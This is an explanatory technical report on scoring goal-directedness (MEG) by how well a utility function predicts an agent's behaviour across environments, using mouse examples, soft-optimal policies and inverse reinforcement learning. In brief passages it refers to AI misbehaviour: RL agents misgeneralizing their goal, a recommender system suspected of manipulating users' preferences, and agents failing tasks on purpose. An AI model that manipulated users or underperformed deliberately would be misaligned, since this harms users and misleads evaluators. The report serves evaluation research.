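# Scoring goal-directedness by how well one shared utility function explains behaviour across environments

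## One goal everywhere or a separate habit for each environment

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. Artificial intelligence researchers want to measure it because good performance in every situation they have tried doesn't show whether a trained system is pursuing one goal throughout or has learned a separate habit for each situation. One way to tell these apart is to test how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. An observer writes the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, predicts how an agent with that function would behave, and compares the prediction with what the agent does. If a single function predicts the agent about as well in all its environments as a separate function for each would, the behaviour looks like the pursuit of one goal.

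A mouse makes this easier to follow. An experimenter puts it in a red room with cheese on one side and water on the other, lets it take one of the two, and repeats the trial many times. Then the experimenter does the same in a blue room. Three mice, or agents, go through this and end up with different records:

| Agent | Probability of taking cheese, red room | Probability of taking cheese, blue room |
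|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When a mouse does not take the cheese it takes the water, so Y takes water with probability 0.8 in the blue room. Within each room, X and Y favour one option equally strongly, so the difference in their goal-directedness shows only when an experimenter compares the rooms. Z is harder to interpret because it favours cheese in both rooms, but only slightly in the blue one. It may care less about cheese there, or the blue room may be dim and the cheese hard to find. We can't tell which from the two probabilities alone.

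The difference matters when the mouse enters a new room, such as a green one. For X, the natural prediction is that the mouse will choose cheese about eight times in ten. This could be wrong, since two rooms are little evidence and the mouse may dislike green, but it is definite enough to test. We can't make a prediction for Y until we decide whether green is more like red or more like blue, and the two habits don't help us decide.

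The same puzzle arises with trained networks. In a maze experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers kept the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training. When they later moved it to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" had required the same moves during training, so no one could have predicted from the training record which goal would carry over. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore builds its test environments with one generator that produces mostly mazes where the two goals require different moves, and another that produces mostly mazes where they require the same moves.

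*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network from the 2021 work and found that it passed up the cheese for the corner in some mazes and went to the cheese in others. This could be Y's pattern, with different mazes triggering different habits. One utility function that values both places and trades them off by distance could also explain the behaviour. Counting how often the network ends up at each place does not show which explanation is right.

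In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) come close to testing for a single goal across many environments. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) to train 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. They then ran each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including some with colours or shapes that no agent had met in training. For each agent, they fitted one number per object, with a higher number meaning that the agent was more likely to reach that object. They fitted the numbers on three quarters of the pairings and tested them on the rest. The numbers correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the test cases, compared with about half for guessing. Training had not rewarded the agents for this consistency, so the result is decent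 evidence that at least some trained agents keep one set of preferences in unfamiliar environments. However, the test only checks which object an agent reaches more often, not how much more often. Z takes cheese more often than water in both rooms, so Z would do as well as X on this test.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the idea of judging a goal by the predictions it yields. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and then what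 it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, the mouse can smell the cheese and likes cheese, so it will probably go to the cheese.

According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity has beliefs and desires in the full sense, "whatever its innards", as the abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) puts it. He does not think that a real goal must also lie behind the successful predictions. The version of his view relevant here is that an observer has grounds to ascribe a goal to the extent that doing so helps predict behaviour.

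The phrase "to the extent that" makes the question one of degree rather than yes or no. Dennett allows that the strategy works "at least a little bit" even on plants and lightning, which few people would say have real desires. It also works only partially on chess players, whose desires nobody disputes. Knowing that a player wants to win rarely lets an observer predict the next move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones. This helps even when the observer's first choice among them is wrong.

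*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves, within its formal model, that every system has some description in terms of goals and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one. This is a good reason to measure how well a goal fits a system rather than only ask whether some goal does, since the answer to that question is always yes.

Dennett's example of a trivial description is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett disqualifies it because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and had tailored the desire to match. A goal therefore has to improve on some prediction that the observer could have made without it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses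 uniform guessing among the available actions as that baseline, and its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over it. The lectern has only one available action, so guessing already predicts its behaviour perfectly and a goal cannot improve on it.

Uniform guessing is a weaker baseline than the one Dennett had in mind. If a mouse always turns left in a room where the cheese is always on the left, the goal of reaching the cheese predicts its behaviour much better than guessing does, but "it turns left" predicts it equally well. Moving the cheese to the right would reveal the habit, because the mouse would still turn left. This is a major reason to score a goal over several environments. Dennett's own account also supports doing so, since he expects a system with rich connections to the world to respond appropriately when it is placed in changed surroundings.

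In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to this whole approach. They argue that a behavioural score of this kind shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot be an objective measure of goal-directedness. Their examples also feature a mouse and cheese. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and whether it would still count as wanting cheese if it wanted it tomorrow.

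They are right that the score depends on the model and that behaviour in a couple of rooms leaves many such questions open. That doesn't necessarily make the score subjective. Dennett grants that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but insists that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Two observers who agree on the actions, the outcomes and how to derive predictions from a goal will compute the same gain for the same mouse. But they have to choose these things first, and a score reported without those choices means little.

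### The mouse as a decision problem

Turning the stance into a number requires a few definitions. An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the rules by which actions change the state. In the red room, the mouse starts at the door, can walk to the cheese or the water, and gets whichever it walks to. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so X's policy at the door of either room is 0.8 for cheese and 0.2 for water. A utility function for this mouse might assign 1 to having the cheese and 0 to having the water.

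Most problems of interest have more than one step, and the standard way to describe them is as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the grid world that MacDermott and colleagues use for their experiments, for example, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended with probability 0.3. Each step also adds some utility, which reinforcement learning papers usually call reward, to the agent's total. The coloured rooms are MDPs with a single decision. If the mouse had to find its way through several corridors first, a turn at the first junction might give it no immediate utility and matter only because of where it leads.

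In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer who knows the environment infers the reward function from a record of the behaviour. IRL researchers usually want to know which goal an agent has, whereas MacDermott and colleagues want to know to what extent the agent can be seen as pursuing a goal at all. The first question can have a clear answer even when that extent is close to zero. For example, if a mouse chooses cheese 51 times in 100, the utility function that fits it best ranks cheese above water, just as for X, but someone who knew this would predict the mouse's choices hardly any better than someone tossing a coin.

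Applying IRL to Y in only one room doesn't show whether Y has one goal or two. An observer would conclude that Y prefers cheese if they applied IRL in the red room, and water if they applied it in the blue room. Each conclusion is correct for the room in question.

### Measuring prediction in nats

An observer needs a measure of predictive accuracy to say how much a goal helps predict behaviour. The usual measure is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. A model that assigned it a probability of 1 scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

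Suppose the model gives X a 0.8 chance of taking the cheese. It scores log 0.8, or −0.22, when X takes the cheese, and log 0.2, or −1.61, when X takes the water. X takes the cheese 80% of the time, so the average score is −0.50. Uniform guessing gives each option a probability of one half and always scores −0.69. The gain from ascribing the goal is the difference, 0.19 nats per choice, which is the figure MacDermott and colleagues give for a mouse that heads for its cheese with probability 0.8. The gain would be the full 0.69 for a mouse that always took the cheese, and it is about 0.0002 for the mouse that takes cheese 51 times in 100.

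Counting correct guesses would ignore how confident the observer was, although it would be simpler. "It will take the cheese" is right 80% of the time about X, whether the observer was nearly certain or only mildly inclined to think so. The logarithm penalises misplaced confidence. A model that gave X a 0.99 chance of taking the cheese would average −0.93, well below the score for guessing, because each trip to the water would lower its total by 4.6 nats. On average, no forecast about X scores better than the true 0.8.

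Logarithms also turn products of probabilities into sums, so the gains from repeated choices can be added, and the total measures evidence. If X makes ten choices and takes the cheese in eight, the total gain is 1.93 nats, which means these choices are about seven times as probable under the cheese-seeking model as under coin-tossing.

Z shows that this measure detects differences in the strength of a preference, which a count of directions misses. Someone who learned Z's habits in the red room and used the same forecast of 0.8 in the blue room would have the preference right but its strength wrong. Their average log score there would be −0.78 nats, which is worse than guessing. A forecast of 0.6 would have scored 0.02 nats better than guessing.

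The score is the share of the predictive gain from separate goals that remains when a single goal is used for every environment. This report calls it the "unification score", which is not an established term. X keeps all of its gain because the same liking for cheese predicts its behaviour in both rooms. Y keeps none, because assuming a liking for cheese improves predictions in the red room but worsens them equally in the blue one. How much Z keeps depends on whether the observer allows for Z pursuing the same goal less reliably in the blue room.

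The result for Y holds only under two restrictions. First, the utility function may depend on cheese and water but not on wall colour, since "cheese in red rooms, water in blue ones" would make Y look as unified as X. Second, the observer may not describe Y as seeking cheese in one room and avoiding it in the other, since that would let a single goal explain two separate habits.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that still predict an agent's behaviour when circumstances change, while spurious goals predict it only in the circumstances already observed. Their measure covers behaviour in observed circumstances, and they leave comparing behaviour across other circumstances to future work.

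## Predicting behaviour from a known utility function

Knowing that a mouse wants cheese does not tell an observer how often it will get the cheese. Mouse X, for example, takes the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who predicted that X would always take it would give X's first trip to the water a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so that one trip would fix the score at minus infinity. An observer therefore needs a rule that turns a utility function into probabilities and allows for agents that pursue their goal imperfectly. MacDermott and colleagues derive such a rule from the principle of maximum entropy.

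The paper's example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves towards or away from it. The utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility (the average utility over many trials) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

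### The most random policy that fits

Suppose an observer knows only the utility function and that the mouse's average utility is 0.6. Many policies fit these facts. The mouse may reach the cheese 80% of the time on either side, or it may always reach it on the right and only 60% of the time on the left. Wanting cheese gives the mouse no reason to do better on the right, so an observer who predicted the lopsided policy would be assuming a difference that the goal doesn't support.

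Under the principle of maximum entropy, proposed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in 1957, the observer should choose the most random policy among those that fit. Entropy measures this randomness as the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The even policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the lopsided one 0.34, so the observer should predict the even one.

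A more practical argument for the same choice is that the maximum entropy prediction has the best worst-case log score, as Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) prove in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Forecasting 0.8 on both sides scores −0.50 on average for any mouse whose expected utility is 0.6, however it divides its successes between the sides. Forecasting 0.9 on the right and 0.7 on the left does better if the mouse favours the right, but averages −0.67 if the mouse always succeeds on the left and succeeds only 60% of the time on the right.

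MacDermott and colleagues fix just the expected utility, because it measures only how well the agent achieves the goal. If the observer also matched how often the mouse goes left, some of the predictive gain would come from knowing the mouse's habits rather than its goal.

They also don't fix a level of expected utility in advance, because that would mean deciding how competent an agent must be to count as having a goal. For the mouse, any level from −1 to +1 is attainable. Each level has its own most random policy, and the observer uses whichever one best predicts the agent's behaviour.

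For a single decision, all of these policies have the same form:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]\right)}$$

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and E[U | a, s] is the expected utility of taking that action there. The numerator gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its expected utility, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the probability of all but the best actions goes to zero. A policy of this form is called soft-optimal.

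When there are only two options, some value of β can reproduce any probability, so the form constrains behaviour only when there are three or more. Suppose the mouse can end up with cheese (utility 1), crumbs (0) or nothing (−1). With β = log 2, each extra unit of utility doubles the probability, which gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. No value of β fits a mouse that gets cheese just as often but ends up with nothing more often than with crumbs. Under the model, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer than those that lose less. An earlier measure of agency by Orseau and colleagues (2018) uses a cruder rule, under which the agent takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random, which would make crumbs and nothing equally likely.

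Economists reached the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models in which a person always takes the best option, but each option's utility includes a random shock that the person can see and the observer can't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the person's choices look exactly soft-optimal to the observer. So a low β need not mean that an agent is careless. The mouse that misses its cheese one time in five may be clumsy, or it may not be hungry on those trials, and the formula is the same in both cases.

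### Choices over several steps

When an agent makes several choices in a row, the observer has to account for where each one leads. Reinforcement learning does this with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the utility it brings at once plus the utility the agent can expect afterwards. In ordinary planning, "afterwards" assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. A soft-optimal agent won't always do so, and its Q-values have to reflect that:

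$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(s',a')\right)\;\middle|\;s,a\right]$$

The second term replaces the value of the best next action with a soft maximum over all actions a' in the next state s'. The last step has no second term, so Q is the expected utility of the final action. The observer computes Q backwards from there to the first decision. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(βQ), with the same β at every step.

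A mouse is at a junction between two corridors, each leading to a fork. The left fork has cheese at both ends, and the right fork has cheese at one end and nothing at the other. Cheese is again worth +1, an empty end −1, and β is log 2. At the right fork, the weights are 2 for cheese and 0.5 for the empty end, so the mouse takes the cheese with probability 0.8. At the left fork, both ends have a weight of 2. Each corridor gets the total weight of its fork, which is 4 on the left and 2.5 on the right, so the model predicts the mouse will go left with probability 0.62. Under ordinary planning, the corridors have equal value, because a mouse that never makes mistakes will find cheese down either one.

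Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives each of the three routes to cheese a probability of 0.31 and the route to the empty end 0.08. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows more generally that when chance plays no part in the environment, the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total utility.

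Some methods apply the exponential rule to ordinary Q-values instead. Rawat and Rust give the example of Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability for each possible reward function. Under that rule, the mouse in the maze would take each corridor half the time. It would reach the cheese on the right with probability 0.40 and each cheese on the left with probability 0.25, although all three are worth the same.

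Because the model treats routes equally, its predictions depend partly on how finely the observer divides behaviour into separate actions. If the right corridor led straight to a piece of cheese with no fork, the model would still predict that the mouse goes left twice as often as right, because there are two routes to cheese on the left and only one on the right. A mouse that is certain of cheese either way has no obvious reason to favour the left.

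The quantity to maximise is causal entropy, which is the sum of the randomness in each of the agent's choices, given only what the agent knows when it chooses. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier maximised the entropy of whole routes, which also includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer explain that using the earlier method in environments where outcomes are uncertain makes the modelled agent seek risk.

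For example, suppose a mouse can choose between a sure utility of 0 and a coin toss between +2 and −2. Both options have an average utility of zero, so with β = 1 the causal model gives each a probability of one half. If the observer instead weights each possible outcome by its probability times the exponential of its utility, the coin toss gets a probability of 0.79, because the exponential of +2 is much larger than the exponentials of 0 and −2. An observer using that model would wrongly expect a risk-neutral mouse to favour the coin toss.

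MacDermott and colleagues prove that any MDP has exactly one maximum entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that this policy is soft-optimal. An observer can therefore search through all levels of competence by varying a single number, β.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

With the model in place, the definition of maximum entropy goal-directedness is short. For an MDP with a known utility function U and an agent with policy π, it is:

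$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm scores the soft-optimal prediction of the agent's action at step t, and the second scores a uniform guess among the |A| available actions. The observer adds up the differences, averages them over the agent's behaviour, and picks the β that gives the largest result.

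For the mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction is also 0.8. The weights for cheese and no cheese must then be in the ratio 4 to 1. Since the two utilities differ by 2, this requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. MEG is then 0.19 nats, the same gain as for X. (MacDermott and colleagues label this policy 0.8, after its probability of success, although its expected utility is 0.6.) The same calculation for mice of varying competence gives:

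| Probability of getting the cheese | Expected utility | Best-fitting β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

An observer who has only a record of the agent's choices can average over the record instead. MacDermott and colleagues call the result an unbiased estimate, which is true for any fixed β, but choosing the β that best fits the same record pushes the estimate up. For example, a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin has a MEG of zero, but fitting β to ten of its choices gives an estimate that averages about 0.05 nats per choice, because most such records don't split five to five. The error shrinks as the record gets longer.

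### Finding the best β

For most environments nobody can solve for β by hand, so MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that finds it by repeated adjustment:

1. Choose a starting value of β and a step size.
2. Work backwards through the environment to find the soft Q-values, and from them the soft-optimal policy for the current β.
3. Subtract the model's expected utility from the agent's. Multiply the difference by the step size and add the result to β.
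4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β settles, then report the gain over guessing.

β should rise if the agent earns more utility than the model, because the model is then not competent enough, and fall if the agent earns less. For the 0.8 mouse, starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the model earns 0 and the mouse 0.6, so β becomes 0.6. The model now earns 0.54, and the remaining gap of 0.06 raises β to 0.66. Further steps bring β to 0.69.

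The gap in utility also equals the rate at which predictive accuracy improves as β rises. With a single decision, the log-probability of an action is β times its utility minus the logarithm of the sum of all the weights. As β increases, the first term grows at a rate equal to the utility of the action the agent took, and the second grows at a rate equal to the model's expected utility. Subtracting the second rate from the first and averaging over the agent's actions gives the agent's expected utility minus the model's.

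The argument carries over to many steps because most of the terms cancel. Gleave and Toyer show this for IRL, and their derivation applies here with a single reward. The log-probability of each action is its weighted Q-value minus the soft maximum for the state it was taken in. The Q-value already contains the expected soft maximum for the next state, which the next step subtracts again. Once everything has cancelled, what remains is:

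$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\log Z(\beta)$$

Here Z(β) is the sum of the weights at the first decision. For the 0.8 mouse, the right-hand side is 0.69 × 0.6 − log 2.5, or −0.50 as before. The cancellation is exact for averages over the agent's behaviour but only approximate for a short record in an environment where chance matters.

Predictive accuracy is also a concave function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a value that is only locally best. The one awkward case is the perfect mouse, where the model's expected utility is always slightly less than 1, so the gap never closes and β grows without limit. This matters little in practice, because the gain is already 0.691 at β = 3 and its limit is 0.693.

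The agent's policy enters the formula only through E_π[U], so two agents with the same expected utility in the same environment always get the same MEG. The lopsided mouse, which always succeeds on the right and succeeds 60% of the time on the left, gets 0.19, just like the even one. An observer who knew its habits could predict it much better, with a gain of 0.36, but the goal of getting cheese accounts for only 0.19 of that. Anyone who has watched a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, can soon predict it perfectly, but its MEG for cheese is zero because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would.

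The algorithm needs the model's expected utility, and finding it requires either running the model's policies in the environment or knowing the environment's rules well enough to calculate what would happen. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation, since an observer who has only a behaviour log from someone else's system can't compute the score.

### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. The first is that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. Utility has no natural unit, so the score should not depend on whether someone writes +1 and −1 or +2 and −2. Doubling the utilities leaves MEG unchanged because the policies with an expected utility of 0.6 on the old scale are exactly those with 1.2 on the new one. The most random policy among them is therefore the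 same, and only its β changes, to half its old value.

MEG can't fall below zero, because setting β to 0 makes the model's predictions uniform, so the best β predicts at least as well as uniform guessing. It also can't exceed the sum of log |A| over all the agent's decisions, because no log-probability is above zero. An agent reaches this maximum when it follows the only optimal policy.

MEG is lower when more than one exit leads to cheese. Suppose a room has four exits, two of which lead to cheese, and a mouse always leaves by the same one of those two. A prediction based on the goal of finding cheese can at best give each of the two a probability of one half, so MEG is 0.69, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four exits. Half of the exits lead to cheese, so finding it is weaker evidence of a goal than if only one did. MacDermott and colleagues find a similar drop in their grid world when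 they make the goal easier to reach.

The maximum also grows with the number of decisions. A perfect mouse in a maze with ten two-way junctions and a single correct route scores 6.9 nats, ten times the score of a perfect mouse with one choice. This is reasonable because a longer task gives an agent more chances to show evidence of a goal, but it means that a score of 2 nats may be good in one environment and poor in another.

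Finally, MEG is zero for any utility function that the agent's actions can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so they all meet the constraint, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. If the cheese is behind glass and the mouse runs towards it every time, its MEG for having the cheese is zero, because nothing it does will get it the cheese. If the utility function rewarded being near the cheese instead, the same behaviour would score 0.69, so how informative the score is depends on how well the observer guesses what the agent is after.

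### Why not use an existing method?

The soft-optimal model comes from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed to infer what a demonstrator wants. The observer lists features of behaviour that might matter, such as time spent on motorways or number of turns. The method then finds the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature. The solution assigns a weight to each feature, and IRL researchers interpret the weighted sum as the demonstrator's reward function.

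This approach works well with imperfect demonstrators. Ziebart and colleagues tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering as demonstrations. A rival method, which searches for a cost function that makes the demonstrated flight optimal, performed poorly because no cost function made flights like these optimal. Maximum causal entropy requires only matching the demonstrator's averages, and the controller built from its cost function hovered at least as well as the demonstrations.

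IRL solves for feature weights by imposing one constraint per feature, and it arrives at a single policy. In MEG, MacDermott and colleagues start with a given utility function, which need not be a weighted sum of features, and construct a family of policies, each with one constraint.

If we put the utility function straight into the IRL formula and measure how well the resulting policy predicts the agent, we are fixing β at 1, and the score depends on the units of utility. For the perfect mouse, utilities of +1 and −1 give an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, even though the mouse is no more goal-directed than before.

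The shortcut works less well for the 0.8 mouse. With the original utilities, it predicts cheese with probability 0.88, which is a little too high, and the gain is 0.17. With the doubled utilities, it predicts cheese with probability 0.98 and scores 0.125 nats below guessing. The same mouse with the same goal would therefore look somewhat goal-directed or worse than random, depending on how the utilities were scaled. Fitting β gives a gain of 0.19 in both cases.

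### Agents that minimise utility

In the table above, the mouse that gets the cheese 20% of the time scores as high as the one that gets it 80% of the time, and the mouse that never gets it scores as high as the perfect one. This happens because MEG covers every attainable level of expected utility, including those below chance. The most random policy at a level below chance has a negative β, which makes worse actions more likely, just as a positive β makes better ones more likely. Multiplying the utility function by −1 also turns seeking cheese into avoiding it, and this does not change MEG.

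MacDermott and colleagues defend giving a high score to an agent that consistently does badly on a utility function, on the grounds that the measure concerns how likely it is that the agent's performance is an accident. A mouse that misses the cheese in all of a hundred trials is no more likely to be acting at random than one that always finds it, so its behaviour clearly has something to do with cheese. But few people would describe that mouse as pursuing cheese, and someone who read only the score could easily think that it was.

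They therefore offer a signed variant, which multiplies MEG by −1 whenever the agent's expected utility is below that of a uniformly random policy. The 20% mouse then scores −0.19 and the 80% mouse still scores 0.19. The signed score is continuous because MEG is zero for an agent that does exactly as well as chance. They keep the unsigned version for simplicity, which is reasonable when an observer tests one utility function in one environment and also reports β, whose sign shows the direction. It is riskier when an observer compares environments, since the sign could change between them.

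*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a later, signed measure that compares how well an agent performs a task with how well it could have performed by making full use of its capabilities. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of them, 0 if it does only as well as random choice, and below 0 if it does worse than random. A signed scale suits a task that someone has given the agent, because failing at the task on purpose should not count as pursuing it. MEG's unsigned scale is useful when an observer doesn't yet know whether the mouse likes or dislikes cheese.

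## Fitting a utility function that is not known in advance

An observer often doesn't know what a system is after. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence users' preferences, without knowing in what way. The observer can then test a whole class of utility functions and keep the one that predicts best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)=\max_{U\in\mathcal{U}}\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)$$

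Here 𝒰 is the class of utility functions, and MEG_U is the score for a single known function U. The observer now searches over the utility functions in 𝒰 as well as over β.

Suppose a mouse chooses among three doors leading to cheese, water and nothing, and takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the class contains only the function that assigns 1 to cheese and 0 to everything else, the best prediction is 0.6 for cheese and 0.2 for each of the other doors, which gains 0.15 nats over guessing. If each outcome can have its own utility, the model can match all three frequencies and the gain rises to 0.20 nats. The extra 0.05 comes from learning that the mouse prefers water to nothing. Adding functions to a class never lowers the maximum gain, so a high score is less impressive when the class is large.

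### Choosing the target variables

Listing the features of the world an agent might care about is usually easier than listing its possible utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues call these features target variables, and consider the class of all utility functions that depend only on them. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. This gives three utility functions, and every other function in the class is one of them on a different scale. The first two give the same MEG because β can be negative. Indifference gives a MEG of zero.

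The target variables must include something the agent can affect, or the score is zero, but they can also include things it can't affect. Suppose a light signals cheese or water, each equally often, and a trained mouse always fetches the one signalled. If the only target variable is what the mouse fetches, its MEG is zero, because it brings cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. If the utility function can also depend on the light, "fetch what the light signals" predicts every trip and MEG is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about agents that take instructions. However, the same freedom would allow a utility function such as "cheese in red rooms, water in blue ones". The observer therefore has to decide, without help from the score, whether a signal is an instruction or just part of the surroundings.

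The score also depends on how finely the target variable is specified. If two exits lead to cheese and the mouse always leaves by the same one, it scores 0.69 when the target variable is cheese and 1.39 when it is the exit. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar difficulty about what counts as cheese. A mouse in a grocery store might or might not accept cream cheese, and legal rights to cheese might or might not satisfy a goal of obtaining it. Each reading gives a different target variable and possibly a different score.

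MacDermott and colleagues accept this dependence and treat MEG as the evidence a particular set of variables provides about an agent's goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables. A high score means little if the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, so their experiments use utility functions that depend on the agent's location instead.

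### Searching for the best function

To search a large class, the observer writes the utility function with adjustable parameters, called θ. These could be a table with one number per state, or the weights of a neural network. The paper's Algorithm 2 extends the search for β to cover them:

1. Choose starting values for θ and β, and a step size.
2. Compute the soft-optimal policy for the current θ and β.
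3. Adjust β as before.
4. For each parameter in θ, calculate how fast the agent's expected utility would rise if the parameter increased, and subtract the same rate for the model. Multiply the difference by the step size and add it to the parameter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score stops improving, then report the gain over guessing.

Step 4 is simplest when the utility function is a table with one number per state. Raising a state's utility raises an agent's expected utility in proportion to how often the agent visits that state, so the algorithm raises the utility of states that the agent visits more often than the model does and lowers the utility of those it visits less often.

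For the mouse with three doors, every utility starts at 0 and β stays at 1, since rescaling the utilities has the same effect as changing β. At first, the model gives each door a probability of one third. After one step of size 1, the utilities are 0.27 for cheese, −0.03 for water and −0.23 for nothing, and the predicted probability of cheese rises from 0.33 to 0.43. The search converges when the model's frequencies match the mouse's, with the utility of cheese 0.69 above that of water, and water 1.10 above nothing.

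The algorithm printed in the paper has two errors to correct before implementing it. The update for θ adds the step to β instead of θ, and the gradient omits a factor of β. The missing factor changes only the length of the step when β is positive, but it moves θ in the wrong direction when β is negative.

When the utility function is a table and β is held fixed, every local maximum of predictive accuracy is also a global maximum. A neural network may have many lower local maxima, because changing one weight alters the utilities of many states at once. The search can stop at one of these even though a very different function would predict better. The resulting score is still a lower bound on the best score in the class, because the function found belongs to that class. A small network may also be unable to express some functions of the target variables, which widens the gap between the bound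 and the best score. If the observer estimates the soft Q-values or expected utilities by sampling, the lower bound is only approximate.

Fitting to a short record instead makes the score too high. A mouse that picks among the three doors at random has a true score of zero, but fitting a table of utilities to ten of its choices gives about 0.11 nats per choice on average. This is roughly twice the error from fitting β alone to ten choices between two options. The lower bound is therefore reliable only when the observer knows the agent's policy or has a long record of its behaviour.

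### Means and ends

Suppose a mouse can take one of three keys. The red and blue keys each open a box that contains cheese 90% of the time, and the green key's box contains cheese 10% of the time. The mouse always takes the red key. If the target variable is cheese, the model must give red and blue equal probability because they are equally likely to yield cheese, so its best prediction is one half for each and MEG is 0.41. If the target variable is the key, the model can predict red every time and MEG is 1.10. The key scores higher even if the mouse cares only about cheese.

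MacDermott and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call the pseudo-terminal goals theorem. Suppose an agent influences a later target T only through a set of variables S, so that once S is known, the agent's decisions give no more information about T. Then the agent's MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T.

The proof turns any utility function over T into one over S. Each value of S gets the average utility of the outcomes that follow it:

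$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)$$

If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese 0, the red and blue keys are worth 0.9 and the green key 0.1. The agent's policy affects T only through S, so the probabilities P(t | s) are the same for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and both lead to the same maximum entropy policies. Any prediction that follows from a goal about cheese also follows from some goal about keys. Goals about keys allow further predictions, such as a preference for red over blue, so the best goal about keys predicts behaviour at least as well as the best goal about cheese.

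The condition on S matters. Suppose only one of two keys opens the box, a light shows which one, and the mouse always takes the right key. If each key is right half the time, MEG is 0.69 when the target variable is cheese but zero when it is the key alone. The key does not carry all the relevant information, because the light affects both which key the mouse takes and whether that key works. If the target variables include both the key and the light, MEG is 0.69 again.

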